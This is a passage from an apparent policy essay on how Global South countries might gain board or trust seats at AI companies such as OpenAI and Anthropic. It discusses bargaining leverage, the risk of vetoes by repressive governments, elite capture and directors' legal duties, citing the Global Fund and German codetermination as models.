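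India has a stronger position. In 2025 Altman called it OpenAI's second-largest market, and later that year the company began offering Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan. Since OpenAI is giving its product away to win users there, it has a reason to listen to the Indian government, which could block it. But India may prefer to ask for data centres and cheap access for itself rather than a seat shared with its neighbours.

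In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them opt out. Abungu and colleagues wrote that December that they knew of no Global South regulator that had investigated the use of AI. The Brazilian case concerned training rather than use, but it suggests that at least one regulator was more capable than they thought. However, the order gave Brazilians no say in what Meta built, and data loses its value as a bargaining tool once a company has copied it.

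**Labour.** Developers have relied on workers in Kenya, India and elsewhere to label data and check models' answers. Sama, a firm that employed Kenyans to label abusive text for OpenAI, ended the work in early 2022, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November. Workers in one country have little power if a company can hire in another. Their power may also shrink. Abungu and colleagues expect AI to replace much of the online work that rich countries now send abroad. If they are right, a coalition that plans to use labour as leverage should do so soon.

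The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, which shows that a poor country can restrict supply. But cobalt goes mostly into batteries, so a shortage would hurt carmakers long before it hurt OpenAI. China has more power over the chip industry because it produces nearly all the world's gallium and has restricted exports of it. Minerals therefore give more leverage to China, which has its own frontier models, than to the countries that most need a seat.

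Each of these would work better if countries acted together. Suppose the African Union's members agreed that an AI company could sell to their governments only if it gave African constituencies a seat. A company that refused would then lose contracts in 55 countries instead of one. But each member could do better by abandoning the agreement, since a company could offer one government a data centre in return for dropping the condition. The countries asking for a third African seat at the Global Fund have held a common position for years, but no one was offering them money to abandon it.

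Timing may matter more than any of these. Chesterman argues that global institutions usually change only after a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second, although governments agreed to protect the ozone layer without a comparable catastrophe. A serious AI accident could make companies and governments suddenly willing to share power. It could also lead the United States and China to take more control, so a coalition would need to have a plan ready beforehand.

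### Repressive governments and vetoes

The danger that a repressive government would use a seat to censor a chatbot depends on whether its representative can pass changes or only block them. A representative with only a veto could stop a company from adding a protection for journalists but couldn't delete an existing one. The government could still win a concession, though, by agreeing not to block other changes.

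A larger outside group would reduce this risk. Suppose it had six members, three from governments and three from unions, charities or affected communities, and a motion needed support from at least three of them. Four members would then have to object to block a motion, so the three governments could not do it alone. The protection would be weaker if a government also controlled the union or charity that filled another seat.

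A company could instead admit only elected governments. But somebody would have to decide which elections were fair, and most of the world's people live in countries that V-Dem counts as autocracies. Leaving out their governments without offering other seats would punish people for having rulers they didn't choose. Exiled groups or members chosen by lottery might fill those other seats, although a repressive government could threaten their families.

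### Delay and capture by elites

Constituency boards can be slow. Some of the people Witter and colleagues interviewed thought the larger health funds had balanced their boards so carefully that decisions became slow and inefficient. An AI company with such a board might lose ground to a less careful rival, over which the outside members would have no power. A delay can also hurt the people those members represent, for example by holding back a better medical model that clinics in Malawi are waiting for.

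The Global Fund's by-laws let its chair and vice-chair take urgent decisions between board meetings, but require them to tell the board at once, explain why the matter was urgent and give a full report at the next meeting. An AI company could let its executives withdraw a dangerous model immediately and have outside board members review the decision afterwards. It could also introduce outside seats gradually, as Anthropic did with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which at first could elect only one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

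Even a board that makes decisions quickly might represent the wrong people. Witter and colleagues found that officials who ran disease programmes gained resources and privileges from the health funds, including trips to international meetings. One South African participant said that charities on boards sometimes put their own interests ahead of those of the communities they served. At an AI company, a minister might support the management in the hope of getting a data centre, or a university might do so in return for free computing time.

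Requiring expertise can also limit who gets a seat. Anthropic says it chooses trustees for their expertise. If outside trustees had to meet the same standard, a constituency could choose the Malawian economist with a foreign doctorate but not the tobacco farmer. Paying for staff would let a constituency choose someone who knows its problems well but has never read a technical report on AI.

A charter could bar outside members from taking the company's money, or a job there, for several years after they leave. It could also require them to publish their votes, but that would show the company and the US government whom to pressure. As a compromise, members could report their votes privately to the constituencies that chose them. Elite capture is also a problem under the present system. One of Anthropic's trustees left to become an executive of the company he had helped to oversee.

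### Directors' legal duties

Directors of a Delaware company owe duties to the company and its stockholders, so a director elected by African governments could not simply follow their orders. The director would also have to keep the company's secrets, even from those governments.

The limit is less severe at a public benefit corporation, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. A director who argued for cheaper access in Malawi would be fulfilling that duty. Members of the Global Fund's board already balance similar duties to their constituencies and to the Fund.

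Companies can already let one group choose a director. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a board seat the company created for a director its recent investors would elect. That was a constituency seat for investors. Anthropic could have created one for people affected by its models in much the same way, although its stockholders would have had to approve the change to its charter.

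Seats on the Trust would involve less of the conflict than seats on the board, because Anthropic set up the Trust to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Outside trustees could choose directors and question them without running the company. They would learn less about its plans than directors do, and any director they elected would still have to use independent judgment.

Since 1976, German law has required a stronger version of this arrangement at companies with more than 2,000 employees. Employees fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Their members owe their duties to the company, as the shareholders' members do. Shareholders can still prevail because their side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break a tie. The employees got their seats through an act of the German parliament, which most of them could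 vote to elect. Kenyans who wanted a seat at Anthropic would need the company to volunteer one or American legislators, for whom they can't vote, to require it.
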